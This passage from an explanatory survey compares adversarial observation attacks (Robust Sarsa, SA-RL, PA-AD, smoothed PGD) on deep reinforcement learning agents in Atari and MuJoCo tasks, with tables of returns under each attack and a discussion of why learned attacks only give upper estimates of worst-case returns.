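Testing an agent against a single attack can be misleading. Robust Sarsa lowered the robust Ant agent's return by 880 points, or about a fifth, which makes the agent look fairly safe. PA-AD lowered it by 5,588 points with the same limit at every step, so Robust Sarsa caused less than a sixth of the possible damage.

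Zhang and colleagues trained another Ant agent in alternation with a learned SA-RL adversary, but the agent remained vulnerable to PA-AD. Its return was 5,359 without an attack, 3,765 under SA-RL and 220 under PA-AD.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* also compares attacks on deep Q-learning agents in Atari games, over 1,000 episodes each. The "lowest Q-value" attack is closest to those of Kumar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. The "best action less likely" attack doesn't rank the other actions.

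| Game | No attack | Lowest Q-value | Best action less likely | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 88 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | 14 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 15 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 6,468 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 938 | 819 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 88 | 30 | 202 | 0 |

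In six of the seven games, aiming for the lowest Q-value did less damage than discouraging the best action. In Pong, the agent still won comfortably under the Q-value attack but lost every point under PA-AD. The attacks also differ in how they search for perturbations, so the choice of target may not explain the whole difference in damage.

An attack that relies on Q-values can thus have a large shortfall for reasons unrelated to when it uses its budget. The size of that shortfall may differ for certified agents, since the agents in both tables had no smoothing noise and the budgets applied to each step.

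### An attack designed for smoothed agents

Sun and colleagues tested attacks on agents that do add noise. Ordinary PGD leaves this noise out of its search.

Their Smoothed Attack adds fresh Gaussian noise to the observation, with the agent's own σ, and runs the result through the agent's denoiser before calculating each step of the search. The search then lowers the probability of the action the smoothed agent would normally take. Researchers can make the same change to other attacks, as Sun and colleagues did for PGD and PA-AD.

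The next table shows their results for one type of smoothed deep Q-learning agent, with ε = 0.05.

| Game | No attack | PGD | Smoothed PGD | PA-AD | Smoothed PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, PGD removed 23.6 per cent of the return, and its smoothed version removed 61.8 per cent. For PA-AD, smoothing raised the average loss only from 48.1 to 55.4 per cent. Nearly all of the increase came from Freeway and RoadRunner, and each average covers only five episodes. On smoothed PPO agents, Sun and colleagues found no clear difference between ordinary and smoothed attacks. In Walker2d, for example, the agent scored 1,077 under ordinary PA-AD and 1,224 under the smoothed version.

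Sun and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations with ordinary PGD made smoothed agents look more robust than they were. This applies to *CROP*, which used ordinary PGD to attack its smoothed deep Q-learning agents. When those agents' returns under attack were above the certified minimum, part of the gap may have been due to the weakness of the attack. A stronger attack could not have lowered returns that already equalled a valid certified minimum.

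The criticism doesn't apply to Kumar and colleagues, whose attack already averaged over the noise and still left a gap. Their policy-smoothing agents also act on a single noisy observation, while the agents of Sun and colleagues take a vote among many. Voting removes much of the randomness that makes an agent hard to attack, so the Smoothed Attack might gain less against policy-smoothing agents.

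The budgets are also far larger than any that policy smoothing can usefully certify. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 size of 4.2. With σ = 0.1 in Pong, that is 42σ in a single step, while the largest Pong budget for which Sun and colleagues report a certificate is 2.5σ for the whole game. Their results show that an attack designed without accounting for the noise can be weak, but they don't show how far it falls short at budgets where the certificate is useful.

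### Why a learned attack gives only an upper estimate

An agent's return under a learned adversary, as under any attack, is only an upper estimate of its true worst-case return. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the strongest of their hundreds of adversaries "determines the true robustness of an agent", but the older Robust Sarsa attack did more damage than SA-RL to five of their 28 agents. PA-AD later lowered the returns of several agents much further, although it did less damage than SA-RL to the ordinary HalfCheetah agent.

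Smoothed agents show the same inconsistency. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, SA-RL barely lowered the score of one of Sun and colleagues' agents, from 6,956 without an attack to 6,785, but Robust Sarsa lowered it to 4,620 and PA-AD to 265. In Freeway, by contrast, the smoothed version of PGD did more damage than the smoothed version of PA-AD, even though PGD doesn't plan ahead.

Picking the lowest of many averages makes the attack look stronger than it is, as with Kumar and colleagues' thresholds, but the effect can be much larger here. Under SA-RL, the robust Walker2d agent's return had a standard deviation of 1,136 over 50 episodes, so the standard error was about 160 points. If 100 adversaries were equally good, the lowest of their averages would typically be about 400 points too low. Retesting the chosen adversary on new episodes would remove this error.

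Later research gives little reason to think that SA-RL and PA-AD reach the true worst case. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that early robust training methods were vulnerable to stronger attacks. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) both describe a 2024 attack that exploits correlations between time steps and lowers the returns of robust agents further. They also cite evidence that some of the best robust Atari agents remain vulnerable to perturbations in directions that do not depend on the agent's policy.
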